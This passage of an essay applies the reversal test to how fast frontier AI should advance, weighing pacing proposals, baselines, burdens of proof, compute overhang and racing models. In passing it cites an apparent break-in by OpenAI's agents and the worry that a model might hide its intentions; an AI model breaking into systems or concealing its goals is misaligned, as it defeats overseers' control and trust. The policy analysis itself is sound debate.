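- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
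- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everybody is complying.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He doesn't give a target speed, and his baseline is unclear. His complaint about the summer suggests that the present rate is already too high, which Ball does not claim. But his fear that self-improvement could outrun human understanding is about the default path.

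In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still wants to slow it down. He proposes a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period like Anthropic's, though he recommended 60 to 90 days and the company has adopted 14. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race.

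How much a waiting period slows AI depends on how fast AI would otherwise go. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each generation of models and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait, which is close to the policy that Ball described, stretches the cycle to 104 days and cuts the speed by 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by 40% to 50%. If automated research shortens the cycle to a single day, as in Hammond's forecast, the 14-day wait cuts the speed by 93%, and the longer waits cut it by 98% or more. These are upper limits, since a company would keep working with its older models during the wait. Even so, a two-week wait hardly affects the present rate but would greatly slow a very fast default path.

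### One policy, two descriptions

An example with made-up numbers shows how this affects the reversal test. Suppose the present rate is 1, the rate on the default path is 5, and a pacing policy would hold the rate at 2. Based on METR's central estimate, the rate in 2024 and 2025 was 0.5.

| Speed | Compared with 2024–25 | Compared with the present rate | Compared with the default path |
|---|---|---|---|
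| 0.5 (the 2024–25 rate) | no change | 50% lower | 90% lower |
| 1 (the present rate) | doubled | no change | 80% lower |
| 2 (the paced rate) | four times | doubled | 60% lower |
| 5 (the default path) | ten times | five times | no change |

The pacing policy cuts AI's speed by 60% relative to one baseline and doubles it relative to another. Critics who call it a slowdown and supporters who say it leaves plenty of progress are therefore both describing the same speed correctly.

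Someone who opposes the policy because it would cut AI's speed by 60% is measuring from the default path. To test their view, one can ask whether AI should go faster than the default speed of 5, perhaps through new subsidies. If they say yes, they simply want more speed. If they say that would also be bad, they have to explain why the best speed happens to be the one that existing policies and competition would produce, even though AI has never yet advanced at that speed.

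Others would like AI to carry on as it is. They think a doubling would be reckless, but they don't want progress to slow either. Under the test, they have to explain why 1 is the best speed. In this example, AI will not stay at 1 by itself, so keeping it there would require cutting the default speed by 80%, a much stronger measure than the pacing policy calls for. Probably few of the 27% of Americans who told AP-NORC's pollsters that the pace was about right thought they were asking for such a cut.

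A person who favours 2 passes the test on either baseline, because they think slower would be better than the default path and faster would be better than now. If they also thought 2 was better than 1.8 and 2.2, they would need to explain how they arrived at such an exact figure, but status quo bias could hardly be the reason, because 2 is not the status quo in any sense.

The argument over pacing may therefore be largely about the default path. thezvi remarks that opponents of the letter want AI to go fast, but that their idea of fast, though rapid by historical standards, is less extreme than what the signatories want to avoid. Two people who both think 2 would be the best speed can still disagree about pacing. If one expects the default path to run at 2 and the other expects 5, the first will call pacing a needless restriction and the second will call it essential. If the first person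 is right, a limit of 2 would be almost harmless, since AI would never exceed it, but the effort of agreeing on it and enforcing it would be wasted.

### Speeds that policy has already changed

Governments have been influencing the speed of AI progress for years, although the phrase "if nobody intervenes" suggests that it has a natural speed. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States set aside $39 billion for subsidies to build chip factories at home, and in the same year it began restricting the export of advanced chips to China. China supports its own chipmakers. Export rules probably slow Chinese laboratories, and may help American ones by leaving them more chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants to keep these rules and backs three bills on chips that he thinks would help. Anyone who supports both pacing at home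 and tighter export rules wants to slow two sets of companies by different means.

Laws that aren't about AI also affect its speed. Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace, which is why Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Liability law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, presumably encourages a slower pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. He says bad political choices led to a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors' money.

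Karpf's argument weakens one defence of the default path, that it is what happens when people leave AI alone. It doesn't follow that the path is too fast. If the subsidies, export rules and competition laws were all good policies, the resulting speed might be good too.

One can define the default path as what would happen under existing policies, but one must still decide whether a policy that is due to expire counts as continuing. Budget forecasters face the same choice. In 2025 congressional forecasters put the cost of extending America's 2017 tax cuts at nearly $4 trillion over ten years, because under existing law the cuts were about to expire. Senate Republicans counted from existing policy, under which the cuts were in force, and found that extending them cost very little. Similarly, letting a tax credit for chip factories lapse on schedule changes nothing relative to existing law,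 but slows AI down relative to existing policy. Voluntary measures can also change the default path. Now that Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait, keeping the wait would mean staying on the default path and dropping it would mean speeding up, although a few weeks earlier the same wait was a new restriction.

### Who has to prove what

The test puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects changes in both directions. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that the burden falls on advocates of a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, made a comparison that supports the opposite view. By his reading, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others at over 90%. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that if engineers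 disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

Belrose and Soares both appeal to custom, but their customs differ because they compare AI with different things. Belrose appeals to the custom of letting new technologies go ahead, and Soares to the custom of keeping people off a structure that might collapse. Neither custom has much to do with which speed is best, but each provides a rule for acting before anyone knows.

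Such a rule amounts to a threshold. Suppose that failing to pace AI when it was necessary would do harm L, and that pacing it needlessly would cost C. If p is the probability that pacing is necessary, it is the better bet whenever pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

p > C / (C + L)

If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If L were 49 times C, it would be 2%, the lowest figure in Soares's range. A civilisation is worth far more than 49 times a bridge user's detour, so the threshold for a bridge is clearly below 2%. With AI, C is much larger than a detour. Amodei opens his September essay by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Delaying medical progress by a year could cause a great many deaths, and anyone who sets a low threshold has to count them. Belrose's demand for proof amounts to a high threshold.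 Justifying it would require arguing that L is not so large, that C is very large, or that governments should need an especially good reason to use force.

That last point is about government power, and it applies more narrowly than the other two. It counts against a compulsory moratorium but not against a voluntary 14-day wait. It also doesn't settle who must justify a rise in speed from 1 to 5. A person who thinks that whoever changes things must give reasons could place that burden on companies that automate their research if change is measured from the present rate, but would place it on whoever tries to stop them if change is measured from the default path.

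Amodei's opinion has changed with the evidence. He writes that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he thinks today's models are an almost endless source of such lessons. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow AI and implies that they have now met it. Amodei would also have companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Mowshowitz is most interested in going further and requiring a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. That would put part of the burden on the developer every time, whatever the speed of progress.

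Bostrom and Ord's burden is compatible with all of these, because it depends on the combination of a person's judgements, not on the kind of action they propose. Belrose and Soares could each avoid it by saying which direction they would prefer. Someone who only doubts that either change would help also avoids it, but may still be applying the wrong threshold.

### What depends on the baseline

If one speed of AI progress has the best consequences, it has them whichever speed people compare it with. Suppose the best speed is 2. It may sound austere when described as a 60% cut from 5 and reckless when described as a doubling from 1, but its consequences are the same. Someone who changes their mind about its merits after hearing the other description is partly reacting to the words.

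The default path is the right baseline for deciding whether the change is worth making. Suppose that value falls with the square of the distance from 2, as in the last section, and that agreeing on a limit and enforcing it reduces value by 4 units. If the default speed is 5, its value is −9, so moving to 2 gains 9 units and loses 4. If the default speed is 3, the move gains only 1 unit and is not worth making, though 2 is still the best speed. Somebody who compares 2 with the present rate will also calculate a gain of 1, but will reject the policy for the wrong reason, because staying at the present rate is not an option.

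Present and earlier rates of progress become relevant again when people consider the burden of adjusting. Companies have ordered chips and started data centres in expectation of faster progress, so they lose most when AI's speed falls below the default path. Schools, courts and the people who defend computer networks have arranged their work around the speeds of the past few years, so they lose most when AI moves faster than that. Hammond thinks capabilities are already improving faster than society can adapt. Defenders of the default path who object to the burden of slowing down should therefore also consider the burden of keeping up.

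Bostrom and Ord were inclined to discount such drawbacks because, for human enhancement, they would come once and the benefits would last. With the speed of AI progress, the drawbacks continue. A society can finish adapting to cleverer people, but at a speed of 5 it must keep adapting, and a slowdown delays new medicines for as long as it lasts.

The charge of status quo bias depends most on the baseline, because it concerns what a person is attached to. Someone who wants AI to hold its present rate may be attached to the present, and someone who wants governments to leave AI alone may be attached to the default path. One can test the second person by asking which speeds they would defend. If they defended the pace that competition was producing in 2025, defend it now that it is about twice as fast, and expect to defend it at five times today's rate, they have approved of speeds that differ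 by a factor of ten. They may have learned something each time that justified the higher speed. Otherwise they need a reason to believe that competition keeps producing the best speed even as the best speed changes.

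## If slowing AI down would be bad, would speeding it up be good?

Someone who opposes slowing AI down has a reason to want it sped up if they object to the lower speed itself, but not necessarily if they object to the means of slowing it. One common objection is that a slowdown would delay cures for diseases. The lower speed would cause that delay however it came about, so a higher speed should bring cures sooner, which is a reason to speed AI up. Another objection is that governments would need intrusive powers to enforce a slowdown. That is no reason to speed AI up, because leaving its speed alone wouldn't require those powers either.

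Let V(s) again stand for how good the consequences would be at speed s, let C₋ be the harm done by the means of slowing AI down by d, and let C₊ be the harm done by the means of speeding it up by d. A person should reject both changes if

V(s₀ − d) − C₋ < V(s₀) and V(s₀ + d) − C₊ < V(s₀).

Suppose slower progress would be better by 3 units and faster progress worse by 3, but enforcing a slowdown would do 5 units of harm. Slowing AI down would then make things worse by 2, and speeding it up would make them worse by at least 3. Someone who believes this rejects both changes and still thinks AI is moving too fast. One way to test for this view is to ask people how they would feel if progress slowed by itself, perhaps because researchers ran short of good ideas. Anyone who would be relieved doesn't object to the lower speed.

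### Cures, safety work and time to adapt

In the essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, a delay would lead to a great many deaths, and an equal acceleration would prevent a great many. Anyone who counts those deaths against slowing down must also count the lives saved in favour of speeding up. They can do so without favouring acceleration overall. Amodei doesn't favour it, because he thinks the danger of going faster outweighs the gain.

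The usual arguments against speeding up are also about the speed itself. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for schools, courts and governments to adapt. Slower progress would leave more, so these arguments support slowing down. People often combine them with the argument about cures to reject both changes, but this rarely works for small changes. Suppose going 10% faster would bring 10 units of earlier benefits and lose 12 units of safety. Going 10% slower should then lose roughly 10 units of benefits and gain roughly 12 units of safety, so it would be an improvement.

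Because the claim is only that the values are roughly equal, someone could still be right to reject both changes. If the extra time gained by slowing down were worth only 9 units, slowing down would lose 1 unit overall and speeding up would lose 2. But this requires the value of extra time to fall from 12 to 9 right around today's speed, passing the 10 units that earlier benefits are worth. Someone could defend this by arguing that safety researchers now have just about enough time, so less would hurt their work and more would hardly help.

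Amodei's belief that researchers can still learn a great deal from today's models counts against that. In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and that people need to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries can also improve within a year, and public opinion can shift faster than that, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

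Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023 partly on the grounds that engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt, so safety researchers have to test their methods on real models, find the faults and try again. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which Belrose thought was already about as well aligned as it could be. Before 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and Belrose thought their theories from that period did little good and some harm.

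If stronger models make for better safety research, it would help to have them sooner, so this argument against slowing down also supports speeding up. It may also favour going fast at first and slowly later. Grace had heard a version of this in 2022, in which the best plan might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work.

The best reply to Belrose is that the time for going fast had passed by 2026. In Amodei's view, slowing down for safety's sake in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a company that delays its next model today can keep experimenting on its existing models, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that today's models have plenty of faults to study. Belrose might answer that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so slowing one slows the other. If so, the staff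 Anthropic has moved to safety work will probably make its models more capable too, and the company will slow down less than it intends.

### Compute overhang

Belrose also warned of a compute overhang, in which computing power piles up unused during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Most proposals for a pause in 2023 would have stopped companies from training stronger models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in such jumps, because nobody would have time to find and fix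 one system's faults before a much stronger one arrived.

This danger comes from the way a pause works and ends. Governments could reduce it by also limiting chips or by lifting the restrictions gradually, though Belrose doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule. The argument doesn't imply that faster progress would be good. Its main premise is that very fast progress is dangerous, so anyone who accepts the argument should also oppose a sharp acceleration.

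Short slowdowns create only a modest overhang from cheaper chips, with 32% more computing power per dollar after one year and 74% after two. Companies might also keep building data centres during the slowdown, which matters more because the computing power used for training has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. In the worst case, they would catch up with the default path in a jump as soon as the restrictions ended. That would waste most of the time gained and be more dangerous than steady growth, but it wouldn't take AI much further than it would have gone anyway.

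Another version of the overhang argument does reverse. If slowing AI down now makes it go faster later, speeding it up now should make it go slower later, because it uses up opportunities that would otherwise accumulate. In a 2023 exchange among people working on AI safety, one of them suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous systems only half a year closer, since investment, chips and trained staff all take time to catch up. Time close to the arrival of dangerous AI might also be worth twice as much as time now, because safety research would be more useful by then. A year's acceleration would then cost nothing overall. More generally, if a fraction k of the time comes back later, and later time is worth r times as much as time now, the net gain from a year's slowdown is

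1 − kr.

If k is a half and r is 3, the gain from slowing down is −0.5, so slowing down is harmful and speeding up is good. If r is 1, the gain is +0.5 and the reverse is true. As dangerous AI gets closer, later time becomes hardly more valuable than time now, so r falls towards 1. The person who made the suggestion guessed that faster progress had stopped being good on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The value of k is uncertain, and a preliminary look at past technologies found no sign that a large advance slowed down later ones. If k is close to zero, almost none of the time gained by slowing down now is lost later.

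Belrose's 2023 argument depends on progress being gradual unless a pause disturbs it. Belrose expected this partly because each increase in computing power brought a smaller improvement than the last. That assumption looks weaker in 2026, since METR's findings at Anthropic show progress speeding up, mostly because of AI itself. If a jump is now likely by default, people who share Belrose's fear of jumps have a reason to support limits on how fast AI improves itself.

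### Rivals and less careful countries

A pause in some countries would send AI research to other countries. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would leave first, that some would stay and work remotely for foreign laboratories, and that governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. This is now a leading political objection to pacing, raised by President Trump among others. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

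If it is bad for a country to fall behind by slowing down, it should be good for it to pull further ahead by speeding up. Trump seems happy to accept this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the world as a whole, because a lead depends on both countries' speeds and need not shrink if they slow down together. The objection about falling behind is therefore only an objection to one country slowing down alone.

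Grace's essay includes a simple game that makes this clearer. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a chance that everything is destroyed, in which case both players lose 10 units. With a 50% chance of destruction, one player's average results are these:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
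|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

With Grace's numbers, it is best to build if the rival builds and to hold back if the rival holds back, as long as the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Whatever the rival does, it is best to build below 45% and to hold back above 90%.

Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the lower limit is sensitive to them. If destruction meant losing 100 units, the lower limit would fall to about 8%. The upper limit would stay at 90%, because a rival who builds exposes both players to destruction anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could therefore be right both to refuse to slow down alone and to want an agreement that everyone slow down.

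Such an agreement may be out of reach. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, and China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Grace replies that if the United States would slow down if not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would do far less than an agreement to limit the speed of AI progress, but it is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI at least a little.

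### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, was unsure about a brief pause but worried that it would become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI, with no fixed end date, by more than ten years compared with leaving it unregulated. Temporary measures can last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's planned three-month suspension of nuclear power grew into a plan to close all its nuclear plants. With AI, officials might demand proof of safety before they let progress resume, and Barnett saw no way to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions.

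A small chance that a pause becomes a permanent ban can matter more than the planned delay. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting fifty years. Its expected length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 years, so someone who considers only the intended year leaves out most of the expected delay.

Barnett also thought that a long ban would be terrible to live under. He expected that training a human-level AI would eventually take only as much computing power as about $1 million bought in 2023, and the price of computing power had been halving every two to three years. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, a decade of technical progress could cancel the increase. Any country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and governments have failed to stamp out tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. Barnett concluded that a ban would probably need a worldwide police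 state to last more than a few decades.

Fear of a worldwide police state is not a reason to want faster AI. Barnett's essay also argues that a ban would postpone great wealth and cures for diseases and ageing, and that argument does support speeding AI up.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the fear of a permanent ban is misplaced, and compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. People are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as they say. This is a good reply. The German example shows that societies do sometimes give up valuable technologies, but Germany had other sources of electricity, and advanced AI may have no comparable substitute.

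Barnett's two fears also make each other less likely. The greater the reward for breaking a ban, the less likely the ban is to last, and a ban that could last without much enforcement wouldn't need a police state. He could answer that each outcome is possible and both are bad, but then he can't assign both a high probability.

His argument is weaker against a slowdown than against a pause. If AI progressed at half speed forever, the next ten years of progress would take twenty. That would be a serious loss, but people would still get the benefits eventually.

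### Objections to whoever sets the pace

Some people dislike the idea of anyone controlling the speed of AI. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the writer of the technology newsletter Stratechery finds national or global regulation of intelligence so repellent that he would rather gamble on people working things out for themselves. "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well," he writes. This is an objection only to the means, so somebody could hold it and still hope that AI slows down of its own accord. It also doesn't apply to voluntary measures such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which restricts only Anthropic. The strongest reply is that other people would share the danger without having chosen it, and they may value survival more than he does.

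Karpf objects to Amodei being the one to set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But he does not approve of the speed that competition has produced either, and considers the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

Other opponents of a slowdown doubt that anyone needs to set the pace. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. If they are right, slowing down would add little safety. But then the companies could presumably go somewhat faster without danger, so this argument also weakens the safety case against speeding up. Leaders who would refuse to speed up on safety grounds have to explain why their companies can guarantee safety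 at today's speed but not at a slightly higher one.

Part of the argument in 2026 has been about motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that dismiss warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders have been amplifying them. It is fair to examine an opinion closely because of who pays for it, but neither side's funding shows how fast AI should advance.

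### "Don't speed it up" without "slow it down"

In 2022, Grace wrote about people who refused to speed AI up but dismissed slowing it down. They may not fail the reversal test, because most of the explanations Grace gives concern the means of slowing AI down, not whether slower progress would be better. People feared that a slowdown would let more reckless countries and companies win, or thought it hopeless to coordinate the whole world. Some worried about betraying friends who worked at AI companies. Some heard "slow down AI" and pictured sabotage or terrorism, overlooking more ordinary options such as asking laboratories to agree on when to pause. Interfering with someone else's project also felt hostile and seemed to need more justification than pursuing one's own. One person can avoid speeding AI up by taking a different job, but slowing it down requires changing what other people do.

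A few of the motives were reasons to speed AI up, so they can't explain why the people who held them refused to do so. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, and others loved the intellectual challenge of building minds.

Grace also noticed that people tended to dismiss small effects, counting a slowdown that couldn't last for ever as no slowdown at all. They had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it absurdly ambitious to persuade governments and companies to hold back.

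Grace's main reply is that societies hold technologies back all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have largely refrained from cloning people, though no shared treaty requires it. These examples show that restraint is possible, but the vaccine ban also supports the case against slowing technology down, since it may have led to many deaths. Grace concludes only that slowing AI down deserves serious thought and is probably a good idea.

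Much of this has changed since 2022. In *robo's Shortform*, a 2024 LessWrong post, robo remarked that from 2013 to 2023 people worried about AI had considered it "gauche" to ask governments to outlaw dangerous systems. By September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown. According to Huamani, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators. Alienating friends at AI companies is much less of a concern now that so many of them have signed a letter asking for the means to slow down.

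People around Grace now disagree about how far regulation should go. Many worry about regulating too much, but Grace thinks that would do tiny harm compared with regulating too little. Grace's conclusion follows if an uncontrolled race is likely to end in disaster, but not for someone who shares Barnett's fear of a ban that lasts for decades.

Amodei wants to slow the field down, yet admits that a leading company like his accelerates it. He justifies this by arguing that rivals copy the good practices of whoever is ahead. His argument defends speeding AI up as a side effect of gaining influence, so he can consistently believe that AI is advancing too fast.

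### The cost of changing speed

Bostrom and Ord used the metric system to illustrate another reason for rejecting both changes, the cost of the transition. The expense of switching would come once, though, and the improvement would last, so the argument succeeds only if the one-off cost T is greater than all the later gains together. If the gain is g a year for n years, this means

T > gn.

If the drawbacks of agreeing on a speed limit for AI equaled three years of the limit's benefits, the limit would have to last more than three years to be worth having.

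The one-off costs of slowing AI down would include negotiating the rules, setting up a system to verify that companies obeyed them, and cancelling data centre contracts. The benefit might be a lower risk of catastrophe. If a slowdown lowered that risk by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a hundred years of world output, the slowdown would be worth a year of world output. Transition costs would justify keeping the current speed only if they exceeded that. Opponents of a slowdown may well doubt that the risk would fall by a whole percentage point, but then they are questioning whether a lower speed would be safer, rather than objecting to the cost of the transition.

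Many of the harms that opponents fear would also last as long as the slowdown did. Inspections would have to continue, and the police state Barnett fears would be a lasting harm. These harms may be good reasons to reject a policy, but they aren't transition costs, and they have to be weighed against the benefits year by year.

The comparison with the metric system also fails because Americans will keep their inches and pounds if they do nothing, whereas AI's speed is likely to change by default. The transition argument can therefore justify not imposing a new speed, but it doesn't show that the old one will continue. Bostrom and Ord also warn that people must weigh transition costs against lasting gains partly by intuition, which status quo bias can distort.

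### Wanting a different speed, or no intervention

Some people need none of these defences, because they want AI progress to be faster or slower than it is now. A consistent accelerationist holds that if slowing down delays cures, speeding up brings them sooner, and that this is worth losing time for safety work. Some accelerationists give particular weight to people alive today, who might die waiting. A consistent advocate of slowing down, as Grace now is, accepts that cures would come later and thinks safety is worth the wait. Both pass the reversal test, but at least one of them is wrong, and each still has to show that its benefit, earlier cures or more time for safety work, outweighs the other.

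People who object only to the means can also reject both changes without contradiction, but they are defending inaction. They have given no reason to think today's speed is good, and they may privately wish it were lower. Their conclusion also depends on which means are available. Barnett suggested that making AI companies buy liability insurance, or requiring licences for powerful systems, might manage the risks without an indefinite pause. If inspectors could check how companies train their models without watching ordinary citizens, his objection to a limit would be much weaker. People who object only to the means therefore have good reason to support the search for better ways of controlling the speed of AI. If they would still refuse a slowdown that needed no enforcement and an acceleration that cost nothing, they object to more than the means, and they have to explain what is good about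 the present speed.

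## Could the present speed be right without anyone having chosen it?

Someone who would refuse to change AI's speed in either direction, even if making the change had no downsides, has to explain what is good about the present speed. They don't have to claim that anyone chose it. Nobody designed the human heart, yet hardly anyone would want theirs to be a third bigger or smaller. If something has been pushing the speed of AI progress towards its best value, as evolution did with the size of the heart, it would be no coincidence if the present speed were the best one.

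### How the heart came to be the right size

Bostrom and Ord accept this defence for the ratio of heart size to body size. Ancestors whose hearts were too large or too small for their bodies presumably left fewer descendants, so over many generations the average ratio settled near the best one. The burden of proof then returns to anyone who thinks the average heart is too small.

The defence works only under four conditions, which Bostrom and Ord think the heart may well meet and human intelligence does not:

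- The quantity plays the same role now as it did when evolution was shaping it. A sweet tooth helped people survive when rich food was scarce, but it now makes many of them ill.
- The trade-offs are the same. A bigger brain once used energy that people could barely spare and made birth more dangerous. Food is now plentiful, and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution had time to find the best value. Some traits help only once they are complete, and the mutations they need may never have occurred together.
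- What evolution rewarded is also good for people. Cheating and cruelty may have helped some ancestors to have more children.

The counterpart to evolution in AI would be a force that has acted on the speed of progress for a long time, in conditions like today's, and that favors speeds that have good results. The need for a long time is already an obstacle. Evolution also acted on a vast number of hearts, whereas AI is advancing in only one world, and nobody can compare it with others where AI went faster or slower.

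Competition sorts companies into winners and losers by their speed relative to one another. A company that moves too slowly loses its customers and suffers alone, whereas one that moves so fast that it causes a catastrophe makes its careful rivals suffer too. Competition therefore weeds out slowness much more reliably than recklessness. Evolution has the same flaw wherever living things compete. Trees in a forest grow tall partly to escape each other's shade, although they would get the same light with much less wood if they all stayed short.

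### Spillovers and races

Economists have long studied whether markets produce new technology at the right speed, and they usually worry that it comes too slowly, as Joshua Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Inventions have spillovers, meaning benefits that go to people other than the inventor. Rivals copy an invention, and customers often pay far less than it is worth to them. Because the company that invented it keeps only part of the benefit, it has too little reason to hurry.

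Harms also fall on outsiders, and companies that bear only part of the harm have too little reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

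These two errors push in opposite directions, so they could cancel out. A simple model shows what that would take. Suppose AI's benefits rise in proportion to its speed and its harms with the square of the speed. If companies receive a fraction a of the benefits and bear a fraction b of the harms, they will choose

speed = (a / b) × the best speed.

Companies that receive 10% of the benefits and bear 10% of the harms choose the right speed, even though they care little about anyone else. If they bear only 5% of the harms, they go twice as fast as they should, and if they bear 20%, they go half as fast. Nothing about how markets work makes the two shares equal. The share of benefits depends on things like patents and how easily rivals can copy a model, while the share of harms depends mostly on liability law and how a disaster would spread.

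In a race, companies also compete for the prize of getting ahead of rivals. That prize is worth a lot to the winner, but much of its value only moves from one company to another. In the model, a prize of the right size could offset spillovers that would otherwise leave progress too slow, but a larger one would make companies go too fast.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) estimates how strong these forces might be. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at one of them would ruin them all. The period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

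The companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. (Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small.) A company in the race would require a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and about 7.5 because it could lose the prize by delaying.

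The 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the value of a lead so that racing companies behave as the scenario assumes, so the model can't show that the real race is too fast. It can show what a race responds to:

| Case in Gan's model | Length of period if companies race | Length under a common rule |
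|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 27.7 months | 69 months |
| Three companies | 18 months | 69 months |
| Four companies | 14.6 months | 69 months |
| Three companies, a lead matters half as much | 29.4 months | 69 months |
| Three companies, a lead matters twice as much | 14.6 months | 69 months |

The speed of the race depends on how many companies take part and how much a lead helps them win customers. The speed that would be best for the companies together depends on neither, because Gan assumes that the total danger at a given common speed is the same however many companies there are. If a fourth company entered or two of the three merged, the pace could change a great deal even though the dangers of AI had not changed. A defender of the present speed would have to believe that the industry happens to have the right number of companies.

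Even the common rule doesn't give the best speed for society. Gan leaves out customers' gains, which would favour going faster, and the losses of everyone outside the companies, which would favour going slower.

Gan does find one arrangement in which companies would slow to the common rule's pace without being told to. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the added danger from its own work. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

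Companies may also restrain themselves out of fear. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, they always race. When it is high, they hold back even without government intervention, because neither can gain by racing. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

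This is the nearest thing in AI to a force that pushes toward a good outcome, but it is unreliable. The companies count only their own lost profits, not everybody else's losses. In the middle range, the same dangers can produce either a race or restraint, so at least one of the resulting speeds must be wrong. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is a practical problem because companies use more advanced models internally than the ones they release.

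Rivalry between countries could push the speed even further from the best one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are almost level and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, they both race, even if they expect a race to end in ruin. Once either state considers losing control bad enough, it prefers to pause whatever the other does. So in this model too, the speed responds to danger, but only as governments perceive it.

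Some of the people who set the speed don't think it is right. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the list. They also cite critics who warn that government limits could mainly protect the leading companies, which is a reason to be wary of what those companies want. But a defence of the speed that competition produces can hardly rely on the competitors' judgement when some of them doubt that the speed is right.

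### Learning in the real world

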